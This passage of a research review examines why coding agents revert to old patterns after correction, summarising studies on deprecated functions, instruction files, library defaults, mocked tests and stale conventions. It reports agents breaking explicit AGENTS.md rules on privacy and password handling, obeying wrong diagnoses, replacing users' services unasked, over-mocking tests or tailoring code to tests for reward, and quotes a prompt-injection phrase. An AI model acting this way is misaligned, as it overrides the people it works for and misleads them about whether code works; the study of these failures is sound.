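A second group of 781 programs adopted the change but did not run. Wrong parameters accounted for 26.6% of these and false assumptions about the function's behaviour for another 16%. Nearly half (47.9%) failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. GPT-5 mini labelled the failures in both groups, and its labels matched the researchers' in 45 of the 50 cases they checked by hand.

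These results come from old models. The best was GPT-4o mini, and the rest were versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 with at most 34 billion parameters. Of the 45 deprecation cases, 27 involve functions that predate December 2023, so many of the replacements were probably in the models' training data. That makes the high adoption rate for deprecated functions less surprising, but also more relevant to users whose model was trained on both the deprecated function and its replacement.

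The bigger limitation is that every prompt was a request to demonstrate the updated function, so the change was the focus of the task. In an ordinary session, the user corrects the model once and then asks for something else, such as a function that computes mean power. The model then has to infer that the correction applies, and adoption rates could be much lower.

### Documentation that agents have to fetch

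A complete correction helps only if the model reads it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published in January 2026, compares two ways of giving a coding agent the documentation for Next.js 16, a web application framework. One is a "skill", a package of instructions and documents that the agent can open when it decides it needs them. The other is an index of the documentation in the AGENTS.md file, which is always in the agent's context.

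| Set-up | Build | Lint | Test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The skill on its own brought no overall improvement, and in 56% of cases the agent never opened it. With an explicit instruction in AGENTS.md to use the skill, the agent opened it in more than 95% of cases, but the results depended on the wording. When told that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and then gave too little attention to the project. In one test, it wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project first, it got both right.

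The index was only 8 kilobytes long and mostly listed where to find each document, so the agent still had to open the files. Vercel thinks the index worked better because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look for documentation. But the index also contained an instruction to prefer retrieved information over what the model had learned in training, and the tests do not show how much of the improvement came from that instruction.

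Vercel, which makes Next.js, chose the tests and has an interest in agents using its framework well. The published percentages all fit a suite of 19 tests, which would make the gap between 79% and 100% four tests. Most of the tests concern functions that were too new to be in the model's training data, such as `forbidden()` and `cacheLife()`. The documentation filled a gap in what the model had learned rather than contradicting it, with a few exceptions such as `cookies()` and `headers()`, which are now asynchronous. The tests are therefore better evidence about stale knowledge than about reversion.

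Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, a larger set of results from March 2026, covers twelve agents and 21 tests. All twelve passed more tests with the documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100% and GPT-5.3 Codex from 86% to 100%, while Kimi K2.5 went from 19% to only 52%. Each agent's second figure is its first plus the extra tests it passed with documentation, so it may not account for any tests that the documentation caused the agent to fail.

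Having to fetch information can also lower accuracy even when the agent has no decision to make. In one experiment by Liu, Peng and colleagues, a search system automatically picked five pieces of documentation for each task. The success rate was 51.0%, compared with 71.4% when the model got exactly the right material. Even when the search found the right function, the success rate was 6.4 points lower, perhaps because some information was missing or the other results distracted the model.

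### The notice in Next.js projects

Vercel has since built the idea into Next.js. Version 16.2, announced in March, adds an AGENTS.md file to new projects by default, and Next.js (2026) gives the January tests as the reason. From version 16.3, the development server adds a notice to that file if it detects a coding agent and the notice is missing. Next.js has also withdrawn its skills for general framework knowledge but kept those for multi-step jobs such as migrations.

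The notice is headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know". In the current Next.js documentation, its text warns the agent that functions, conventions and file structure may all differ from its training data. It tells the agent to read the relevant guide before writing any code and to heed deprecation notices. The guides come with the installed version of the framework, so they match the project. Developers can turn the notice off with a setting, but if they just delete it, the development server puts it back.

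The notice is an unusual correction because it doesn't name any wrong calls. It is meant to make the model less confident in all its knowledge of the framework, and it leaves the details to the guides. The developers therefore don't have to list every change, but an agent that reads the notice without opening the right guide has only a general warning that something may be wrong.

### When more documentation does not help

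In other settings, documentation did not help agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on business platforms with and without access to the official documentation. On ServiceNow, access lowered the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 6.3%, partly because the agent spent so many of its steps reading. On GitLab, access made no difference to accuracy and roughly doubled the cost. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested bug fixing in projects whose source code the agent could read. Of 58 tasks, the agent solved 33 with only the bug report, 30 with additional retrieved context and 29 with a compact description of the code. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give no sign of a benefit.

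The likely reason is that these agents already had the information they needed, either in their weights or in the source code. A model that knows both calls but prefers the old one would also have what it needs, and no manual covers a user's wish for fewer comments. A correction about style or tests can still be too vague. "Don't mock so much" doesn't specify which components the user wants to keep real, so a model could follow one reading and appear to revert under another. "Leave out the comments" is already complete, so this explanation does little to account for a model that starts adding comments again.

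### Obedience to wrong instructions

If models generally resisted context that conflicts with what they would otherwise do, they should at least resist plainly mistaken instructions. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 538 short Python programs with bugs. Five models each tried to fix every program under two conditions. In one, the instruction correctly identified the bug. In the other, it confidently placed the bug in a different part of the code and told the model what to change there.

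| Model | Fixed with the right diagnosis | Fixed with the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 (96%) | 459 (85%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 (90%) | 323 (60%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 (90%) | 353 (66%) |
| GLM-5 | 466 (87%) | 302 (56%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 (74%) | 313 (58%) |

One program crashed because it called the method `to_back`, which was misspelled as `to_backt` in its definition. The wrong instruction attributed the crash to the code that handles turning right while facing left. The model followed the instruction and rewrote that code, which had been correct, without fixing the misspelling.

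When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether these instructions pointed to the real bug, the models mostly said no. So the models often followed instructions they could recognise as bad. They used little or no reasoning, but in a smaller test, more reasoning did not improve the fixes, and several models reached their output limit before producing any code.

The table somewhat overstates the harm of a wrong diagnosis, because it uses the right diagnosis as the baseline, and that is also a useful hint. A better baseline is the third condition, in which the models had to find the bug themselves. The three open models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder, clearly did worse with the wrong diagnosis than in that condition. A failed fix also doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction, since it may ignore the instruction and still not find the bug.

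The researchers then took programs that a wrong instruction had made worse and gave the models up to five more rounds, each with a new wrong diagnosis and a test that the current code failed. The models did not become more likely to stop following the instructions as the evidence against them grew. An agent this compliant would probably also follow an outdated instruction file, so making models more obedient is not a safe way to prevent reversion.

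These instructions were very detailed. Each named a place in the code and a specific change to make there, and the model acted on it immediately. They also had to override only the model's assessment of a program it had just seen, which is probably much easier than overriding a habit it has learned from thousands of examples.

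## Third explanation: the model has learned to prefer certain libraries, styles and tests

According to the third explanation, a model returns to an old pattern after being told "leave out the comments" or "test against the real database" because training has taught it to prefer that pattern. In these cases, the model is not missing any fact that documentation could supply.

Much of this view rests on post-training, in which people or other models score a model's answers, or a program runs the code and checks the result. Training then shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original probabilities. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, the odds between two possible answers, A and B, change like this:

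odds of A after post-training = odds of A before × exp((score of A − score of B) / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose that before post-training a model writes four functions without comments for every one with a comment on each line. The people who score its answers find the commented version easier to read and give it 0.3 points more, and β is 0.1. The odds of a commented function then rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so the model writes about five commented functions for every uncommented one. A slight but consistent preference among scorers could therefore turn a style that few human programmers use into the model's default, which the frequency explanation had trouble accounting for.

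Real training only approximates this formula. Post-training also rewards models for following instructions, which should make corrections more effective, even though it could also strengthen the habits being corrected.

### Libraries and languages

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured which libraries and languages eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, use when the prompt leaves the choice open. The library test used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with reference solutions, and left out any task that named a library used in its reference solution. Each model answered every task three times, with a prompt that required an external library but didn't say which one.

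NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks (63%) whose reference solution did not use it. Those answers may still be correct, since a reference solution is only one way to do a task. A task probably counted if any of its answers imported NumPy, in which case the share of individual programs that imported it was lower than 63%. The requirement to use an external library might have encouraged needless imports, but the preferences were similar when the researchers relaxed that requirement in a smaller test.

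The models kept choosing NumPy where the reference solutions did without it, which suggests that they prefer certain libraries. Twist and colleagues also consider the models' choices narrow, because each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries out of the thousands available. That count is weak evidence, because the reference solutions to the same tasks used just 34.

In a second test, the models wrote the first code for five kinds of new project, 100 times each. For a database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. Their choices varied more for deep learning projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch every time, GPT-4o mini used TensorFlow in 97% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used TensorFlow in 75% and PyTorch in 25%. The two Claude models come from the same company and probably learned from similar code, so the amount of code for each library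 probably doesn't fully explain their choices. Post-training could account for the difference, but so could model size or a different mix of training data. Twist and colleagues list post-training and the popularity of libraries and languages in public code as possible causes of the preferences, but did not test one against the other.

To test for programming language preferences, the researchers chose five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform and a system-level application. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for this kind of work.

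The researchers then asked the models to rank the best libraries or languages for each project, and compared these rankings with what the models had used. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ<sub>b</sub>, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The recommendations predicted the models' choices only weakly. As in the fresh-session check from the first section, a model that recommends one language and writes in another evidently has the relevant knowledge but prefers the second when it writes code.

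### The default tools of Claude Code

These models are now old, but newer ones also have strong defaults. The most detailed figures come from Amplifying, a company that studies which products AI agents choose. It sells private benchmarks to makers of developer tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents' defaults matter. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (February 2026), Ong and Vikati gave Anthropic's coding agent open requests such as "add user authentication" in four small projects. Of the 2,430 responses they collected from three models, 2,073 contained an identifiable main choice.

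The models chose GitHub Actions for automated builds 94% of the time and Stripe for payments 91% of the time. All three models had the same top choice in 18 of 20 categories when the researchers compared similar projects, such as JavaScript projects with other JavaScript projects. Rewording a request changed the result in about a quarter of cases.

The models chose Zustand, a library that web applications use to keep track of their data, 57 times out of 88. They never chose its older rival Redux, although they clearly knew of it and mentioned it 23 times. Redux was the standard choice for years, so frequency in the training data should favour it. Similarly, the models chose the newer testing tool Vitest 101 times and the established Jest 7 times. Ong and Vikati point out that they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data, and that Claude Code's system prompt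 may also affect the choices. Still, the results for Redux and Jest show that a large amount of old code using a tool doesn't guarantee that models will strongly prefer it.

In a later edition, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the company ran the same prompts on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. These newer models more often wrote a feature themselves instead of using an existing product:

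| Model | Training data ends | Custom code, all categories | Custom code for caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, and Redis is the usual product for it. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache. Fable 5 wrote its own in 16 of 28 cases, but not for lack of knowledge, since each time it named Redis as the later replacement. Redis dates from 2009, and five more months of training data can hardly have made it much rarer. The first three models also share a cutoff date but differ widely on caching, though some of that difference could be chance because there were so few cases per model.

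Rewards in training could plausibly explain the shift. A cache the model writes itself runs immediately in a closed test environment, while Redis needs a server and other products need an account. In one project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system and explained that only the user could create the account and keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. A model rewarded for code that works immediately might learn to avoid such dependencies. But Amplifying can't see how Anthropic trains its models, and Claude Code's software may also have changed between the two rounds of tests.

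Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed on whether to build something or use an existing product in 95% of 248 shared prompts, and on the exact tool in 80%. When asked for a feature-flag service (which switches features on and off), Fable 5 picked PostHog nine times out of nine, while Opus 4.8 split its choices among three products. The two models' training data end in the same month, so this difference again suggests that the data alone do not determine a preference.

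Neither Twist and colleagues nor Amplifying told the model to use or avoid any particular tool, so their tests measured defaults. A model that writes its own cache when asked to "add caching" may still use Redis every time it is asked for Redis.

### Services replaced in users' own code

A model's habit can also override a choice the user has already made. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that had missing variables and used Dragonfly, a free open-source tool, to recognise speech. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service from the company that makes Gemini. GPT-3.5, given the same request, only fixed the bug.

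The researchers then built 17,014 prompts for 30 kinds of application and gave them to seven models. In some prompts, they asked for a new program. In the others, they supplied a program that already used a particular service and asked the model to debug it, translate it to Java, add tests, add a feature or remove dead code.

For new programs, they measured how unevenly a model spread its choices among providers with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality:

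GI = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*<sub>i</sub> / (*n* Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of providers and *x*<sub>i</sub> is how often the model used provider *i*, with providers ordered from least to most used. The index is 0 if all providers get the same share. With ten providers, it is 0.81 if one gets 91 uses out of 100 and the other nine get one each. The median index across models and applications was 0.80.

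For the prompts with existing code, the researchers measured the modification ratio, the percentage of cases where the model replaced the user's service with another provider's. All seven models had preferred providers, mostly Google and Amazon, and models sometimes made these replacements without being asked. Some may have been necessary, particularly in the translation task, since a service with good support for Python may have none for Java, but that reason doesn't apply to debugging.

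Coding models may prefer Google's speech recognition service simply because many Python tutorials use it. DeepSeek-V2.5 used it in 98.6% of its answers for speech recognition, though its Chinese developer had no obvious reason to teach it that preference. Results like this from other models make it less likely that Gemini favours Google's products because Google trained it to.

The user's existing code shows a preference for a service, but it isn't an instruction to keep it. The closest thing to an explicit correction in this study was a set of prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote to counter the bias. These prompts reduced the replacements but didn't eliminate them, which is some evidence that a model's preference can survive an instruction, though the models were from 2024.

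### Web pages that look alike

Style habits are easiest to see in web design. In the *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark*, a small test published on a personal website, Claude built ten pages without any guidance on appearance, for subjects as different as a coffee shop and a fitness dashboard. Eight of them used the typeface Inter. Three AI models rated the pages' originality at an average of 4.6 out of 10. Other companies' models have the same tendency. *Mine, Sample, Render* (October 2026) describes pages from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 as collapsing to a very specific look across 100 different briefs.

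The model starts from the same probabilities on every page, so if the font Inter is its most likely choice, it will keep using Inter, whereas a human designer who used it last week may feel like trying something else. Each page may look reasonable by itself, and the habit only becomes obvious when someone sees several.

*How Claude's Skills Transform AI-Generated Frontend Design* (Berkowitz, 2025) summarises Anthropic's post "Improving frontend design through Skills". The post argues that models use safe fonts and predictable gradients because they draw on the mainstream designs in their training data. The summary calls this effect "distributional convergence". This is the frequency explanation applied to design. The proposed remedy is a skill with detailed instructions on fonts, colours and animation.

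Anthropic's published instructions show how hard it is to ban a default. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, October 2025) includes a prompt that tells Claude to avoid Inter, Roboto, Arial and purple gradients on white backgrounds. The same prompt warns that Claude still tends to converge on common choices, such as the typeface Space Grotesk, which had apparently replaced Inter as a default.

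Suppose a model gives Inter a probability of 60%, Space Grotesk 15%, and 25 other typefaces 1% each. If a ban removes Inter completely and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged, Space Grotesk becomes the most likely choice at 37.5% (15/40), and the others rise to 2.5% each. A request for something distinctive could raise Space Grotesk's probability further if the model has learned that designers use it to look distinctive.

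Another prompt in Rajasekaran's guide deals only with typefaces. It bans Inter and recommends Space Grotesk by name. If the team used similar wording in its earlier tests, the instructions may also have helped create the new default.

Claude's defaults have since changed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a house style of cream backgrounds, serif type such as Fraunces or Playfair, and terracotta accents. The guide calls this default persistent and says that an instruction like "don't use cream" tends to make the model switch to another fixed palette. Anthropic's *Frontend Design* plugin, which has more than 1.1 million installs, is meant to prevent such sameness. The current version of its skill lists the cream style as one of three looks that AI-generated pages fall into regardless of subject. The other two are a near-black background with a single bright accent, and a newspaper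 layout with thin rules and dense columns.

Frequency explains Inter much better than it explains cream and terracotta, which most websites don't use. Post-training could have produced the newer look, but this is a guess, because Anthropic does not explain where the house style came from. If the people or models who scored Claude's pages marked down anything generic, one distinctive style may have scored best and become the next default. Fraunces and Playfair Display were on Rajasekaran's list of recommended typefaces, which at least shows that Anthropic's staff considered them good alternatives.

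When a user bans cream and gets another stock palette, the model has followed the instruction, so this isn't strictly a reversion. The user wanted a page designed for their business, but the instruction didn't include that. Anthropic recommends giving the model a concrete alternative, down to the exact colours, and says that Opus 4.8 follows such specifications precisely. It gives no success rates, but the advice is consistent with the results for deprecated functions, where naming the replacement made a large difference. Correcting a preference may not require documentation, but a more complete instruction can still change the result.

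*Mine, Sample, Render* reports that Kimi K2.6 did not consistently follow an instruction to avoid JavaScript on its pages until the researchers emphasized the rule more. Almost every modern website uses JavaScript, so this looks like a trained habit overriding a clear instruction, although the paper does not report how often the model broke the rule.

### Comments and error handlers

There is less evidence about style within the code. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tend to over-engineer by adding extra files and unnecessary abstractions. It supplies an instruction telling the model not to add comments to code it hasn't changed or error handling for situations that cannot occur. So Anthropic knows about these habits and thinks an instruction can reduce them.

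Either habit could earn rewards in training. Comments help someone who has to judge unfamiliar code quickly. A catch-all error handler can keep a program running after a mistake, so the program may pass a check it would have failed by crashing. Both ideas fit the formula at the start of this section, but testing them would require comparing the same model's code before and after post-training.

Some apparent reversions of style probably come from an instruction's unclear scope, as in the second explanation, rather than a learned preference. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 interprets prompts literally, especially at low effort settings, and does not carry an instruction over from one item to another on its own. If a user says "leave out the comments" about one file, the model may therefore still write comments in the next.

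### Mocked tests

A mock makes a test easy to pass because it gives whatever answer the test's author has chosen. In this example, the function should count the active users in a database, but the query asks for a table called `user` when the real one is called `users`:

```python
# accounts.py
def count_active(db):
    query = "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM user WHERE active = 1"
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()[0]

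# test_accounts.py
import sqlite3
from unittest.mock import Mock
from accounts import count_active

def test_with_mock():
    db = Mock()
    db.execute.return_value.fetchone.return_value = (3,)
    assert count_active(db) == 3

def test_with_database():
    db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
    db.execute("CREATE TABLE users (name TEXT, active INTEGER)")
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES ('Ada', 1), ('Bo', 0)")
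    assert count_active(db) == 1
```

The first test passes. The mock accepts any query, including one with a wrong table name, and returns 3 because the test configured it to. The second test creates a small real database in memory and fails because the database has no table called `user`. The first test only shows that the function passes on whatever number it gets back.

Mocks are also useful, because they keep tests fast and let them run without a network, and human programmers often use them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined whether agents use them more, by analysing over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 public projects. It identified 48,563 commits by agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot from the names in the author and co-author fields. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits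 added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

Agents also relied more heavily on one type of stand-in object, the "mock". Mocks were common in both groups, at 95% for agents and 91% for others, but the others also often used fakes (57%), which are simplified working versions of a component, and spies (51%), which record how the program uses the component.

The gap of ten percentage points is real but not huge, and most of the agents' test commits added no mocks at all. The method could also bias the gap in either direction. It detects mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" in names in the code, so agents would seem to mock more if they labeled their mocks more explicitly than people do. But some commits counted as human probably contain AI-written code that nobody credited to an agent, which would make the true gap larger. Agents may also work on different tasks than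 people do. In the projects where agents were most active, the figures were 36% for agents and 28% for people.

These are again defaults. All 2,168 projects had a configuration file or folder for an agent. Hora and Robbes recommend that developers include instructions about mocks in such files, but they did not test whether these instructions change what the agent does.

The reward formula shows how training could teach an agent to mock. Suppose a developer gives the agent one point whenever the tests it has written pass. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a mocked test passes 95% of the time and a test against a real database passes 60% of the time. With β at 0.1 as before, the odds that the agent writes a mocked test rise by a factor of e<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 33. An agent that had written one mocked test for every three real ones would now write eleven mocked tests for every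 real one. Nobody would have intended this, and the mocked tests would earn points without checking that the code works with a real database.

The weakness in this argument is that a developer worried about such shortcuts will reward the agent for passing tests that it didn't write and can't edit, so its own tests won't directly increase its reward. Mocks could still increase it indirectly. If the training environment has no database or network connection, mocked tests may be the only kind the agent can run, and a finished run probably scores better than one that stalls on a missing server.

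Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically, but finished commits cannot show what an agent was rewarded for. Direct evidence would come from counting mocks in the same model's tests before and after training with a particular reward. The closest evidence is Anthropic's prompting guide, which says that Claude can focus too heavily on making tests pass at the expense of a general solution. One would expect this from a model rewarded for passing tests, but the warning is about program code that the model tailors to existing tests, and Anthropic does not name the cause.

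### Instructions that oppose learned values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues put an explicit rule in a project's AGENTS.md file and gave the agent 12 programming tasks in a row. Each task gave the agent an opportunity to follow or break the rule. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs for each version of the experiment.

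Each rule favoured one value over another. In one project, a function for sending out user records had a setting called `anonymize`. The rule required `anonymize=False`, with the explanation that other teams needed the full data and had a legal agreement to use it. The opposite version required `anonymize=True`. The researchers ran both versions with ordinary code, and again with added comments against the rule. Some were casual tips from a colleague, and others were urgent notices about legal compliance. The researchers then used a simple text search to check which setting the agent had used.

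If agents just found it hard to remember rules, they should have broken both versions about equally often. Instead, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly broke the rules that went against privacy or security:

| Rule in AGENTS.md | Value it opposed | Models that often broke it when comments argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Send user records without anonymising them | Privacy | GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 |
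| Write account passwords into the source code | Security | GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 |
| Use a stored login instead of checking it again | Security | GPT-5 mini |

When the rules protected privacy or security, these two models rarely broke them, even when comments argued for it. Grok Code Fast 1, however, drifted most clearly away from a rule that protected privacy, and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok may have had less safety training than the others. If so, post-training would determine which rules an agent tends to break, but they had no way to check this.

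The asymmetry might also come from the comments. A notice about fines for a privacy breach is a stronger argument than a remark about losing some accuracy, so an agent with no prior preference might still respond more strongly to the notice. That response could even be right, since a careful programmer who found such a notice would stop and ask before sending out personal data.

Without the comments, Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule. GPT-5 mini never broke the rule against anonymising without the comments, but broke it almost constantly with them. Both GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke the rule about passwords even when no comments argued against it. But another model, which read the transcripts for signs of a deliberate choice, did not confirm that these violations were deliberate, so the agents may have just failed to apply the rule. Over 12 tasks, then, a learned preference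 was mostly not enough to override an explicit rule.

All three pairs of values involve safety, which developers deliberately train models to protect. Probably nobody set out to teach a model to prefer Inter or line-by-line comments, and such preferences may be weaker than those involving safety. Saebo and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to choices such as readability against performance. Their projects were also small, and they designed the rules to force a choice between two options.

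The timing of the violations resembles the NumPy case more closely than anything in the studies of defaults. When GPT-5 mini was told to use a stored login and comments argued against this on security grounds, it followed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. A fixed preference cannot explain that change, just as training frequency could not explain the NumPy reversion. The context did change, as comments against the rule accumulated.

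## Fourth explanation: other text in the context favours the old pattern

According to the fourth explanation, a model can revert because it copies or obeys other text in its context, even if its weights do not strongly favour the old pattern. A user's correction is usually a small part of what a coding agent reads. The repository may contain hundreds of calls to the old function, and its instruction file may still recommend that function. The conversation often also contains the model's own earlier code, which used the old pattern and prompted the correction.

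This adds a factor to the odds formula from the first section:

odds of old call = odds from the weights alone × effect of other text × effect of the correction

In the invented NumPy example, the correction brought the odds of `np.trapz` down to 1 to 10. If the second file sits among functions that all use `np.trapz`, and these raise the odds by a factor of 40, the old call becomes four times as likely as the new one, although the weights and the correction are the same as for the first file. This would explain why the model complied once and then reverted, even under greedy decoding. A factor of 40 is plausible, since the gap Wang and colleagues found between outdated and up-to-date surrounding code corresponds to a factor of very roughly 10 to 90.

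### Outdated instruction files

According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 74.4% of open-source projects that have instruction files for agents include at least one rule about code conventions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after they were written.

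Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file by building 40 small Python projects in which the file and the code conflicted. In one project, the file prescribed `print` for status messages, but the existing modules all used the `logging` library. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each had to add a feature to every project. The request didn't mention conventions, but each feature involved four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's.

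Each agent did this twice per project under two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the user's instruction file contained an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the outdated file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% | 90.1% |
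| Choices matching the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Choices matching the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% | 91.4% |

Without the extra sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still followed the file in most of its choices. One reply described the existing modules as the part that violated CLAUDE.md. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 replies. It rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. With the extra sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code and all tests passed.

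These results would be weak evidence about priors if the files had only prescribed what the models write by default. Xu and Wu therefore tested each of their 16 kinds of convention in both directions, so some files prescribed `print` over `logging` and others did the opposite. A model that always wrote its default would have matched the file only about half the time. Xu and Wu do not give separate results for the two directions, so defaults may have had some influence. But even if every departure from a file occurred where the file opposed the model's default, the agents still followed the file in nearly 80% of the cases where the two conflicted.

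*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. In all 39 trials, agents followed a written standard over code that contradicted it, even when the standard prescribed practices that a model would normally avoid, such as using floating-point numbers for money.

So an outdated line can produce code that looks like the result of a trained habit, and a written rule can override such a habit. In another test by Mohammadi and colleagues, the existing code always showed the better practice. Agents used that practice 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with an outdated one. The 33% result suggests that existing code alone often fails to change a model's default.

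### Instructions rank above tool output

Xu and Wu attribute their results to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, with an introduction telling the model that it must follow the instructions exactly. Codex CLI also uses a user message, but without the emphatic introduction. The project's code arrives as tool output when the agent reads the files.

Developers train models to prioritise system and user messages over tool output. This protects against prompt injection, where someone hides text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will read. In Xu and Wu's view, the same training makes models prioritise an outdated line in the instruction file over the code it once described correctly.

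From this they predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that they would follow the code instead if told to prefer it. Both predictions held, but the second is a weak test of whether agents rank their sources, since a model that generally obeys explicit instructions would probably pass it either way. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents follow the standard because of its authority, because it is prose rather than code, or because of the order in which they read the material. One could test the ranking directly by moving the outdated line, word for word, into a document that the agent has to open with a tool.

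If Xu and Wu are right, hundreds of old calls in a repository should not be enough to override a correction, because the correction is an instruction and the calls are tool output. An outdated line in the instruction file would be more likely to override it, since the two have a similar rank, but Xu and Wu did not test that combination. The ranking does not always hold. In Saebo and colleagues' experiments, code comments, which agents also normally read as tool output, led GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to break rules in AGENTS.md.

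### Three outdated lines from real projects

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied outdated lines that they found in three open-source projects. Each project had moved some of its files, but its instruction file still gave the old path. One line contained a command for running tests, another gave the location of some code, and the third described the procedure for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, fixed 22 small bugs with the line left as it was, corrected or removed. Over 732 runs, the agents used the old path this often:

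| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The outdated line in the third project probably had no effect because fixing its bugs never required the file that the line named. An outdated line seems to matter only when the task leads the agent to what the line describes.

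The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the problem didn't show in the final code. The old test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, and the agents piped its output through another program, which made the shell report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this command, its first check of the fix therefore ran no tests. Sonnet also made more tool calls per run with the old command than with the corrected one (7.8 against 5.8), though Mehtiyev and colleagues treat that difference as exploratory.

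The agent cited the instruction file beforehand in only two of the 133 runs that used an old path. A user watching such a session would see no reason for the agent's choice and might well blame its training. Correct information in the request did not always prevent the error. In the procedure case, Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs where the bug report named the module that now contained the faulty function. No agent edited the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would start with the same outdated line.

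The 20 runs that used the old folder after the researchers had removed the line are harder to attribute to the context. No instruction file still named that folder, and the agents guessed it from the structure of the code. The guess may partly reflect what the models have learned about how projects are usually organised. Correcting the line instead of removing it prevented the guess every time, which fits the earlier finding that naming a replacement works better than ruling something out. But these are only three cases, and a file path differs from a coding habit.

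### The model's own earlier replies

The model's previous replies are also part of its context. Training teaches a model to predict text that fits what came before, so code that uses the old pattern in an earlier reply can act as an example to continue. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency "conversational inertia".

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting mistakes in a model's earlier answers while it kept a running sum. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate its later answers became, although this did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

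*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of long conversations. The researchers split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, average performance on six kinds of task, including Python programming, was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models often proposed a full solution too early and then relied too heavily on it.

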